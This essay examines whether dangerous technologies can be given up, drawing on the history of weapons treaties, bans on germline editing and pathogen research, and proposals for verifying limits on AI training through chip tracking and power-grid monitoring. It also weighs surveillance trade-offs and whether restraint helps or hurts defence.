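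Historians still do not know what the Soviet government wanted biological weapons for. Part of the answer, according to Zilinskas, is that Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and its leading scientists promised the military new weapons as a way to get genetic engineering into the country. Their ambition resembles the "competitive need to know" that Joy feared, although commercial rivalry played no part in it.

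The United States may also have made matters worse. In the late 1960s it ran a deception campaign implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. In the 1970s the government also declassified many documents from its old programme, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design. Although the United States had given up the weapons, it had published some of the knowledge behind them, which Joy thought most important to limit.

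Other countries cheated too. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s while a member of the convention, and Iraq, which had signed but not ratified it, produced anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War of 1991. The American State Department (2025) lists China, Iran, North Korea and Russia in the biological weapons chapter of its annual report on other states' compliance. The department accuses North Korea of having "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme (Radio Free Asia, *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program*, 2025). Its accusations against China are less definite. They concern research with possible military uses and a failure to disclose past work (The Washington Times, 2025). These are one government's assessments, and outsiders have little means of checking them.

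### The inspection protocol of 2001

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. The talks collapsed, but the United States remained a member of the convention and still sends delegates to its meetings.

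CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes negotiations in Geneva in August 2026, where members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) questioned wording about whether verification should be "legally-binding". Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in recent sessions. By the end of the meeting, delegates had agreed 93.5 percent of their report at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But they work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, and an Italian ambassador warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*. Even a complete agreement would not start inspections, because on verification the draft mostly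 sets out what members should discuss next.

Still, CBW Events credits the convention with an "underlying success", since biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared. Most countries that could have made such weapons apparently have not, though it is hard to know how much of this is due to the convention.

### Chemical weapons

Governments had tried more often to renounce chemical weapons and had mostly failed. In 1899 they agreed not to fire shells whose purpose was to spread poison gas. Germany began its large gas attacks in the First World War by releasing gas from canisters, which the agreement did not cover. A 1925 protocol banned the use of gas but let countries keep it, and several reserved the right to retaliate with it.

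The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which took effect in 1997, also bans possession. It covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but members may still make the same chemicals for industry, medicine or research. Police may use tear gas on rioters, although soldiers may not use it in battle. Unlike the biological convention, it has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

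Every country except Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia and the United States held more than 90 percent. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both long after the original deadline of 2007. Members have now destroyed every declared stockpile, and no other treaty has eliminated such a large arsenal.

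The Chemical Weapons Convention's weak point is that members may not declare all their weapons. Syria joined in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine. In 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. Britain blamed the Russian government, which had declared in 2017 that its stockpile was fully destroyed. According to Giordano's *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (2026), European governments reported a case that year involving epibatidine, a poison found in certain frogs.

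Syria's government used gas mostly against people who could not retaliate in kind. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, think this is the usual pattern. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale but did not use it against armies that could retaliate. On this view, fear of retaliation does more than law to prevent the use of gas in battle, and the treaty protects countries with strong armies better than it protects rebels and civilians.

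### Cloned and genetically edited children

The announcement in 1997 that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly, led many countries to ban the cloning of children. Britain, for example, made it a crime in 2001 to implant a cloned embryo in a woman, but still licensed scientists to clone embryos for research. Attempts at a global treaty failed because governments disagreed about that research, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The United States has no federal statute against cloning a child, although several states do.

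Nobody is known to have cloned a human. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, attributes this simply to very low demand. The method is also still unreliable. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogates and got two healthy animals. Few doctors would try that with women even if it were legal, so the ban has never been tested much.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Such heritable genome editing is a form of the germline engineering that McKibben wanted to forbid. The girls' father had HIV, so He had tried to disable the gene CCR5, whose protein the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to an unknown risk for little benefit. A third edited child was born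 later.

Chinese guidelines of 2003 prohibited He Jiankui's implantation of gene-edited embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty. A court in Shenzhen instead convicted him in December 2019 of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable genome editing, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it.

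Sandberg mentions the case in support of Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible, unless scientific and technological development stops altogether. One scientist with modest resources got around the rules, but his colleagues condemned him, his government jailed him, and no one is known to have repeated the experiment. A single breach like this does not show that bans are pointless. Because the conjecture is about the very long run, a ban that holds for fifty years does not refute it.

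Demand for editing is likely to grow, because it might eventually prevent serious inherited diseases. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether it could be done safely. If the technique becomes reliable, states may find it harder to keep the bans that held while it was crude.

### The pause on pathogen research

The American government has also used funding to restrain its own scientists. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics called such work gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a germ new or stronger abilities. Its defenders said it would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature. In 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza,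 SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten. It did not apply to researchers working without federal money. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with panel review of proposed experiments. It is unclear whether the pause made anyone safer, since the same kinds of experiment could resume and few ever went to the panel.

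In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order for a new halt. Agencies were to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House had written a stricter policy, and to stop funding such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. That summer the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. The White House missed its 120-day deadline for the policy. Both halts show that a government can easily stop research it funds but has trouble saying which research is dangerous.

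### Studies of technologies that people gave up

Single cases can support almost any conclusion, so several researchers have compiled many of them. Scharre and Lamberth surveyed attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They chose cases in which someone had tried to restrain a weapon, so their list includes failures. They ask how much states wanted restraint, given the weapon's usefulness and horror, and how feasible restraint was. The table gives some of their examples.

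| Weapon | What states agreed | Usefulness in war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers meant to blind permanently | Complete ban | Low, since lasers that dazzle briefly are still legal | Has held so far |
| Submarines | Limits on how to use them | High | Collapsed in wartime |
| Bombing from the air | Limits on targets | High | Collapsed in wartime |
| Nuclear weapons | Most states agree not to acquire them | Very high | Spread slowly, but their owners keep them |

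Simple rules did better than complicated ones. An army can understand "no gas" and see when an enemy breaks the rule, but requiring submarines to surface and warn merchant ships before sinking them put the submarine crews in danger. Scharre and Lamberth also found that whether an agreement was legally binding made little or no difference. The United States and the Soviet Union both held back from neutron bombs without a treaty. This finding probably does not extend to companies and scientists, because courts can fine or imprison them, while governments are hard to punish.

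AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for harder cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up over harms that would fall on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then picked promising ones to study. They have completed three:

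- Solar geoengineering would cool the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost, but scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments.
- Many countries have banned nuclear power or regulated it so heavily that few companies build plants.
- In human challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards rarely allow them.

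AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that social norms can be strong enough to hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. The main weakness it acknowledges in its evidence is that the benefits would have gone mostly to the public, so it is unclear whether any company or government gave up a large gain. Because the researchers looked for cases of restraint, their cases can show that restraint happens and suggest why, but not how often it happens. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists plausible cases that the group has not investigated, including nanotechnology and the genetic engineering of humans.

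In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas starts from Joy's essay and asks whether relinquishment is viable. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust", a planned Soviet internet and a 10-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller proposed. He also notes that states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a bomb. Only the governments that stopped because they feared the risks or wanted to honour a treaty relinquished anything in Joy's sense. Others ran short of money or lost interest after a bureaucratic quarrel.

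### Conditions that recur

Whether states give up a weapon depends mostly on how useful it is to them. The states that rely on nuclear weapons have kept them, though they are more horrible than chemical weapons by almost any measure. A substitute can make a weapon easier to give up. Having nuclear weapons made it easier for Nixon to renounce biological ones, and having dazzling lasers made it easier for armies to accept the ban on blinding ones.

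Moral revulsion helps renunciations hold, though it follows no consistent logic. Scharre and Lamberth note that it isn't obvious why poison is worse than many other ways of dying in war, yet taboos against it appear in many cultures and go back thousands of years. The modern conventions built on these taboos. Revulsion seems to work best against weapons that armies can do without. It may also take time to develop, so it may come too late to help ban a technology before it harms anyone.

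Sandberg adds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive, visible facilities and one authority makes the decisions, and tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. *Restricting dangerous research* reports that under these rules the law professor Peter Junger could not have had foreign students in his class. Programmers abroad wrote encryption software anyway, and in 2000 the Clinton administration dropped most of the controls. Encryption was an extreme case of what Joy called knowledge-enabled technology, because anyone could copy it for free.

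### What the record leaves out

In 1985, the largest violation in the history of the Biological Weapons Convention was under way, but someone reviewing the treaty that year would probably have called it a success apart from one suspicious anthrax outbreak. Successful cheating looks the same from outside as compliance, so a decade without a discovered violation is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. If we think there is a 20 percent chance that a certain country has a secret programme, and a 50 percent chance that such a programme would be exposed within ten years, then ten years without exposure should lower our estimate only to about 11 percent.

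Bans on useless technologies also make the record of restraint look better than it is. In 1977 states agreed not to use large-scale weather modification as a weapon. Sandberg counts this as a successful ban but also reports that nobody has made weather modification militarily useful, so armies would have had little to use even without the treaty.

Maas describes a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, while projects cancelled at the planning stage leave little record. Later observers may also assume that a cancelled technology could never have worked, when in fact somebody chose to stop. He therefore thinks the known cases may understate how often restraint happens. Both biases are real, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

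Whether a renunciation has held also depends on the standard used. Scharre and Lamberth count a treaty as successful if it restrains most states, even if a few cheat. That is reasonable for weapons whose harm depends on how many countries have them, but too lenient for a self-spreading plague. If each of 190 countries had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a secret programme in any year, we should expect nine or ten programmes over fifty years, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 13,000. Sandberg found that none of the bans he looked at had been completely effective.

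### From weapons to commercial research

Joy knew that he was extending the lesson of weapons treaties to technologies that are "naturally much more commercial than military". This is harder than it looks, because the biological and chemical conventions prohibit using biology and chemistry for weapons but leave the industries alone. Drug and chemical companies therefore gave up almost nothing they could sell, whereas a ban on assemblers or on advanced AI would take away the product itself.

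The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the closest precedent for states giving up a profitable and widely used technology. Under it, countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, and production has almost ended worldwide. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, which made the agreement much easier to accept. Violations can also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within about two years the emissions had fallen.

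Commerce can also make a ban easier to enforce. Sandberg observes that companies avoid legal uncertainty and most researchers work openly and want funding and prestige, whereas criminals have already accepted the risk of prison. Stopping sales also slows development, because manufacturers learn to make things cheaply by making more of them. AI Impacts argues that this happened to nuclear power after about 1970. Even secret patents may be enforceable, though Joy doubted it. The American government has issued secrecy orders on patent applications for decades, and Sandberg reports that they seem to have kept inventions out of the public domain and discouraged others from building on them, even after officials lifted the orders.

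Restraint would still be difficult for AI. Maas notes that past restraint was more likely when a technology needed long development with nothing to sell along the way, and when a single institution controlled it. Many companies are developing AI, and they have products to sell at every stage. AI Impacts adds that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, while a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, so a ban as effective as the restrictions on nuclear power might not be enough. It also expects violations to be harder to spot. Anyone building a nuclear plant without permission would attract attention early on, but a data centre training an AI system may look much like one updating a search engine.

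## Whether a ban can be verified, and at what cost to freedom

Joy admitted that it would be hard to verify whether people had given up dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Because companies were pursuing these technologies so widely, he thought verification would have to resemble the system for biological weapons on a far larger scale, and cover computer networks as well as buildings. This was an odd model, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, and he knew that companies would not want outsiders to see their trade secrets. He hoped that new kinds of intellectual property protection would reassure them, but did not describe any.

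He also argued that the difficulty of verification is directly proportional to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Nobody could test the exact proportion, but the basic idea is sound. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90 percent knows that it is not ordinary power station fuel, which is usually below 5 percent, but a tank of growing bacteria could belong to either a weapons programme or a vaccine factory.

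Joy thought nuclear technology had been easier to monitor because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and atomic tests released radioactivity. He overstated the separation a little, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can go on to enrich it for bombs. Inspectors therefore have to keep returning.

### What an inspector can observe

| Sign | Nuclear weapons | Biology | Molecular nanotechnology | AI training |
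|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh | Germs, which multiply from a tiny sample | Probably ordinary chemicals | Advanced chips from a few factories |
| Buildings | Reactors and enrichment plants, some of them underground | Often an ordinary laboratory | A physics laboratory now, perhaps a desktop later | Conspicuous if large, ordinary if small |
| Energy use | Reactors give off a lot of heat, but centrifuges need little power | Unremarkable | Unknown | High and nearly constant |
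| Equipment | Specialised centrifuges and reactor parts | Fermenters and DNA synthesisers with many lawful uses | Vacuum chambers and microscopes with many lawful uses | Chips, fast networks and cooling |
| Staff | Specialists, mostly working for governments | Very many trained biologists | Few so far | Few at the frontier |

Nuclear inspectors can track plutonium by weight. They treat about 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, and if that much is missing from a plant's accounts, they can demand an explanation. A worldwide network of sensors also detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Even so, the public learned of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz from an exile group, in 2002.

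Counting is much less useful in biology, because someone can remove a speck of bacteria and grow more. Counting supplies occasionally works. In the 1990s UN inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons. A smaller programme would not have needed enough nutrient to raise such suspicion.

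The nanotechnology column is mostly guesswork, and the signs would become fainter if later projects were smaller, as Peterson feared.

### Monitoring chips and data centres

For verification, AI is closer to nuclear work than to biology, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' job into tracking new chips, watching the chips in declared data centres, and finding hidden chips.

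Tracking new chips is the easiest of these for now. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features, and three firms make the high-speed memory. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If they lost track of any, they could halt production.

Inspectors of declared data centres can borrow methods from START, the nuclear arms treaty the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of the gates as highly feasible within two years, and suggests pointing cameras at the chips so that nobody can remove or alter them.

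It is harder to know what the chips are doing. Most proposed bans would still allow inference (the use of existing models), which runs on the same chips as training. But training and inference draw power in different patterns. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites work that distinguished them at a data centre's electricity meter, and reports doing so from further up the grid. An inspector could therefore learn something about the work without reading a company's code, though a determined cheat would presumably try to disguise the pattern.

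Hidden chips are the hardest part of verifying a ban. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think the owners of roughly a million chips might remain unknown after a more thorough search.

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. The equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Deliberate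 concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

The container is a serious problem for strict bans. At the processing speed Parshall assumes, 100 H100s would take about five months to carry out 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues. They would take about four years to reach the Sanders bill's threshold of 10²⁵.

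### Searching the power grid

Parshall looked for much smaller sites, with only 16 chips each, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Developers could spread a secret training run across many of these and combine the results over the internet. Each site, including cooling, would use about 26 kilowatts at all hours, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses have such a steady load, so a site with its own meter would stand out. Utilities have found similar loads before. BC Hydro in Canada compared readings along its lines, which helped cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each of the growers' sites used 20 to 40 kilowatts.

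A careful cheat would instead hide the chips behind the electricity meter of a large business. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide 16 chips, so inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. If they visit a share s of the sites, and k sites contain hidden chips, the chance of missing all k is (1 − s)ᵏ. The table shows how many visits inspectors would need for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site with hidden chips within two years. The last row applies the same formula to the treaty's limit.

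| Operations in the secret run | Hidden sites needed | Random visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | About 130 | About 2,700 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | About 24,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | About 91,000 |

American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so the first two rows are realistic but the last is not. A lower limit protects people better in theory, but smaller violations are harder to catch because they can be hidden in fewer places.

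These figures are optimistic in other ways, because Parshall assumes that inspectors always recognise hidden chips when they visit, that the meter readings are genuine and that nobody generates power off the grid. Those assumptions are safer for a government to make about its own companies than about a rival government, which might falsify the readings.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the legal and internet scholar Milton Mueller objects that the computing behind AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of computing infrastructure. His objection seems too strong while the leading developers depend on chips from so few factories. It will become more convincing if they learn to train dangerous models on scattered or ordinary hardware.

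Verification would also become much harder once someone had trained a dangerous model. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the trained model. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle a warhead, but nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

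### Why most alarms would be false

When cheating is rare, even good inspectors will flag far more honest laboratories than cheats. Suppose 10 of 10,000 laboratories are secretly doing forbidden work, and an inspection catches 90 percent of cheats but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest laboratories. Inspectors will flag 9 cheats and about 500 of the 9,990 honest laboratories, so fewer than 2 percent of those flagged will be guilty.

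Follow-up inspections help a great deal. The table shows the average results if inspectors return to every laboratory they flagged, with the same accuracy each time.

| Round | Laboratories inspected | Cheats flagged | Honest laboratories flagged | Guilty share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| Second | 509 | 8.1 | 25 | 24% |
| Third | 33 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 85% |

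About 540 extra visits clear nearly all the innocent laboratories, but they also give the cheats more chances to pass, and nearly three of the ten now escape. This is a poor result if one escaped cheat could release a plague. Even the first round has only a 35 percent chance of catching all ten.

The calculation also assumes that errors in repeated inspections are independent. But if inspectors flag a laboratory because it grows a dangerous germ for a vaccine, they will find the same germ when they return. To learn what the germ is for, they would need different evidence, such as purchase records, private notebooks or interviews with staff. Follow-up inspections are therefore likely to be more intrusive than the first, and most of the people subjected to them will have done nothing wrong. Joy's principle matters here because inspectors will flag a larger number of honest laboratories if permitted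 and banned work look more alike.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Inspectors can visit a laboratory, but Joy's worst fear was an individual who might not need one. In 2019 Nick Bostrom generalised this fear in his vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

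Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the three features of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require countries to cooperate. And people have many different motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom illustrated the danger by imagining that nuclear weapons had been easy to make at home. Banning them would have achieved little, because the police could not have watched every home.

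Bostrom thought giving up technology in general was unpromising, but he favoured avoiding particularly dangerous research. As a more general safeguard, he proposed extremely effective policing within countries and much stronger governance between them. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer if someone seems to be preparing an attack. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers worldwide would have to investigate about 8,000 innocent people daily.

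Surveillance would do little to stop governments from racing to build a weapon, so Bostrom also wanted global governance. He did not claim that the hypothesis was true or that the protection would justify the surveillance. But he pointed out that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but a later government might use it more.

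### Objections to surveillance and global government

More's fear that a worldwide ban would bring authoritarian control is a serious objection even for someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe, because a world dictatorship with perfect surveillance might be impossible to overthrow.

The law professor Craig Lerner objected to global governance before Bostrom published his hypothesis. Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, compares advocates of global governance to the builders in Genesis, who wanted a tower that would keep them safe from another flood. He argues that nation-states are more accountable to their citizens and that having separate, competing authorities often has advantages. He thinks a global sovereign with modern technology and "a crusading faith to save Mankind" would threaten humanity more than separate states do.

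Having separate authorities is an advantage when only one of them needs to succeed, as in deflecting an asteroid, but a weakness when a single failure is enough for disaster, as with a plague that could escape from the least careful country. Verification does not require a world government, however. Under START, two hostile states inspected each other and remained sovereign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the two states even shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights.

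Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to stop. The astronomer Milan Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković fears that surveillance could slide into totalitarianism, which would radicalise more people and seem to justify more surveillance.

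A novel is weak evidence that surveillance creates more attackers, and the increase would have to be large to defeat the purpose of surveillance. If surveillance stopped 90 percent of attacks, it would have to multiply the number of attackers by more than ten before more attacks succeeded than without it. But if a single success would be catastrophic, even a modest increase in attackers is alarming.

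Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that societies know which few to avoid. This would help keep bans narrow, but it could also give an attacker a list of things to try. Nielsen worries that knowing a destructive recipe exists may be almost enough for someone to find it, and he thinks scientists should resist the temptation to prove that such recipes are possible.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage, and warns that "bad cases make bad law". His objection is a good reason not to build universal surveillance now, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because past trends may reveal little about a new discovery. Nielsen recalls, for example, that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

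Nielsen asks whether surveillance could come with strong guarantees of privacy and liberty. He notes that most existing systems have little outside oversight, so they could be improved a great deal. He has not yet proposed a design.

### Bans on rare equipment

Supporters of a narrow ban on rare equipment can reply that inspectors would not need to watch everyone. Researchers quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describe computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and chip monitors track machines rather than people. Rarity also reduces false alarms. If the forbidden work needs a machine that only 100 of the 10,000 laboratories own, inspectors can ignore the other 9,900 and will still flag 9 cheats, but only 4 or 5 honest laboratories.

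This reply is strong while the equipment stays rare. As training becomes more efficient, governments would have to monitor smaller sites or restrict research. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favours restraint, suggests enforcing limits on research by tracking AI researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Governments would then also be monitoring people, though far fewer than Bostrom imagined.

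Even a search for machines can intrude on private life. Sacramento's electricity utility helped police look for cannabis growers by giving them lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued. A search for sites with 16 chips could use a threshold about seven times higher and so exclude nearly all homes.

### Voluntary, selective and general bans

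Under voluntary restraint, nobody has a right to inspect anyone. To learn whether others are complying, scientists rely on what others publish, what colleagues notice and what funders ask. This restricts freedom very little. It may be enough for mirror life while nobody can make it, but it offers almost no assurance about a secretive company or military laboratory.

Selective bans vary widely in how easy they are to verify. Inspectors could check a limit on large AI training runs mostly by tracking chips and electricity use. A rule against free-living replicators would be much harder to check once molecular factories existed, because inspectors might have to read the design files in every factory to see what it could make. A ban on one kind of virus experiment would require similar access to biologists' notes and samples. These bans leave people free to do most kinds of research, but researchers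 have to accept close inspection.

A general ban can be simpler to check at any one site. If all use of a machine is illegal, inspectors only have to confirm that it is absent or switched off. Barnett suggests this as a last resort for AI chips. States would cut the power and let inspectors from rival countries verify it, and nobody could use existing models. Under a general ban in genetics, however, inspectors would have to go into hospitals, farms and universities and decide which ordinary work counted as genetic engineering.

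## Whether restraint strengthens or weakens defence

Inspectors will miss some cheats, so people who give up a dangerous technology may still have to defend themselves against someone who hasn't. Joy argued that defensive shields would come too late and be too dangerous. He quoted the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who suspected that a complete defence against missiles might be possible in a century or so, but that the same research would produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles.

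Glenn Reynolds, the law professor who had helped draft Foresight's guidelines, thought Joy's proposed limits could prolong the danger they were meant to reduce. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*, he conceded that dangerous uses of nanotechnology might have an advantage at first, but he expected people to be able to contain them once the technology matured. He argued that the limits could slow down constructive uses, "thus actually lengthening the window of vulnerability".

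Both men therefore expected attackers to be ahead for a time. Joy doubted that defenders would catch up in time, while Reynolds thought they would catch up sooner if nobody held them back.

Reynolds took his main evidence from the history of biological weapons. In *Wait a Nano-Second…*, Reynolds and Kopel (2000) argued that the 1972 convention backfired. They wrote that both superpowers had given biological weapons a low priority before it. Once the Americans were likely to abstain, the Soviet Union could hope for a decisive advantage, so it created Biopreparat and greatly expanded its work. They argued that a ban on nanotechnology would likewise give outlaws an extra reason to develop it. Their argument adds a historical example to Max More's charge of unilateral disarmament.

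Zilinskas dates the Soviet decision to before anyone had signed the convention, which weakens the example. Soviet leaders may have been reacting to Nixon's earlier renunciation, but if the American deception campaign had convinced them that the United States was continuing the work, they were not trying to exploit its restraint. Nixon also let defensive research go on, so his decision did not slow defence in the way Reynolds feared.

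### Merkle and Joy at Stanford

On 1 April 2000, Joy and Merkle debated relinquishment at a Stanford symposium organised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. According to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Merkle gave three reasons against it: without research, people don't understand what they are talking about; bad guys will get the technology anyway; and technology can save lives. He also distinguished offensive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from defensive ones, such as castles, and wanted more research to find out which kind nanotechnology was.

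Joy asked Merkle whether biological weapons favoured attackers or defenders, and Merkle replied, "I'm not sure," according to *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, a report on the website Slashdot by an attendee, csy. Another attendee, in Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), remembered the question as one about nanotechnology and thought Merkle had fudged his reply. The Slashdot report called the answer embarrassing, but a commenter defended it. The commenter also recalled a show of hands in which about half the audience thought nanotechnology favoured attack and about a third thought it favoured defence, but over two thirds wanted more study.

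Merkle's answer was reasonable, because biology has no single balance between attack and defence. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which suggests that defenders can win. But an attacker can choose a germ for which nobody has a vaccine, and even with very fast work on COVID-19, the first thoroughly tested vaccine was authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Still, Joy had found a weakness in Merkle's position. If scientists could not say which side biology favoured after more than a century of studying germs, a government that waited for the answer on nanotechnology might not get it before somebody built a weapon.

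Merkle sounded more confident in an article excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Merkle in Spectrum*. He expected widespread sensors to reveal arms build-ups, and replicating factories to "rapidly churn out the needed defenses in huge quantities". An attacker's factories could presumably make weapons as quickly, so the outcome would depend on how much warning defenders had.

### How fast replicators could spread

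Freitas tried to calculate the warning time for gray goo. He started with the smallest machine he thought could eat living matter and copy itself. It would have about 70 million atoms and a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, close to that of the smallest viable cell. Freitas estimated from the speed of Drexler's proposed robot arms that the machine would need at least 100 seconds to copy itself, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

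He estimated that the carbon in all living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of these machines. If every new part starts working as soon as it is finished, the total mass after t seconds is

M(t) = M₀e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ, the time constant, is the time the mass takes to grow by a factor of about 2.72. The mass has to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³², whose natural logarithm is about 76. With a time constant of 100 seconds, this takes about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

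The time constant is easy to mistake for the doubling time, which is 69 seconds here. If the mass doubled every 100 seconds instead, the 109 doublings needed would take about three hours.

Travel time is one of two other limits that make a two-hour catastrophe very unlikely. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second from a single laboratory would need about a month to cover the Earth. They could cover it in 40 minutes only if somebody released them at a million evenly spaced sites, which would have to be a deliberate attack.

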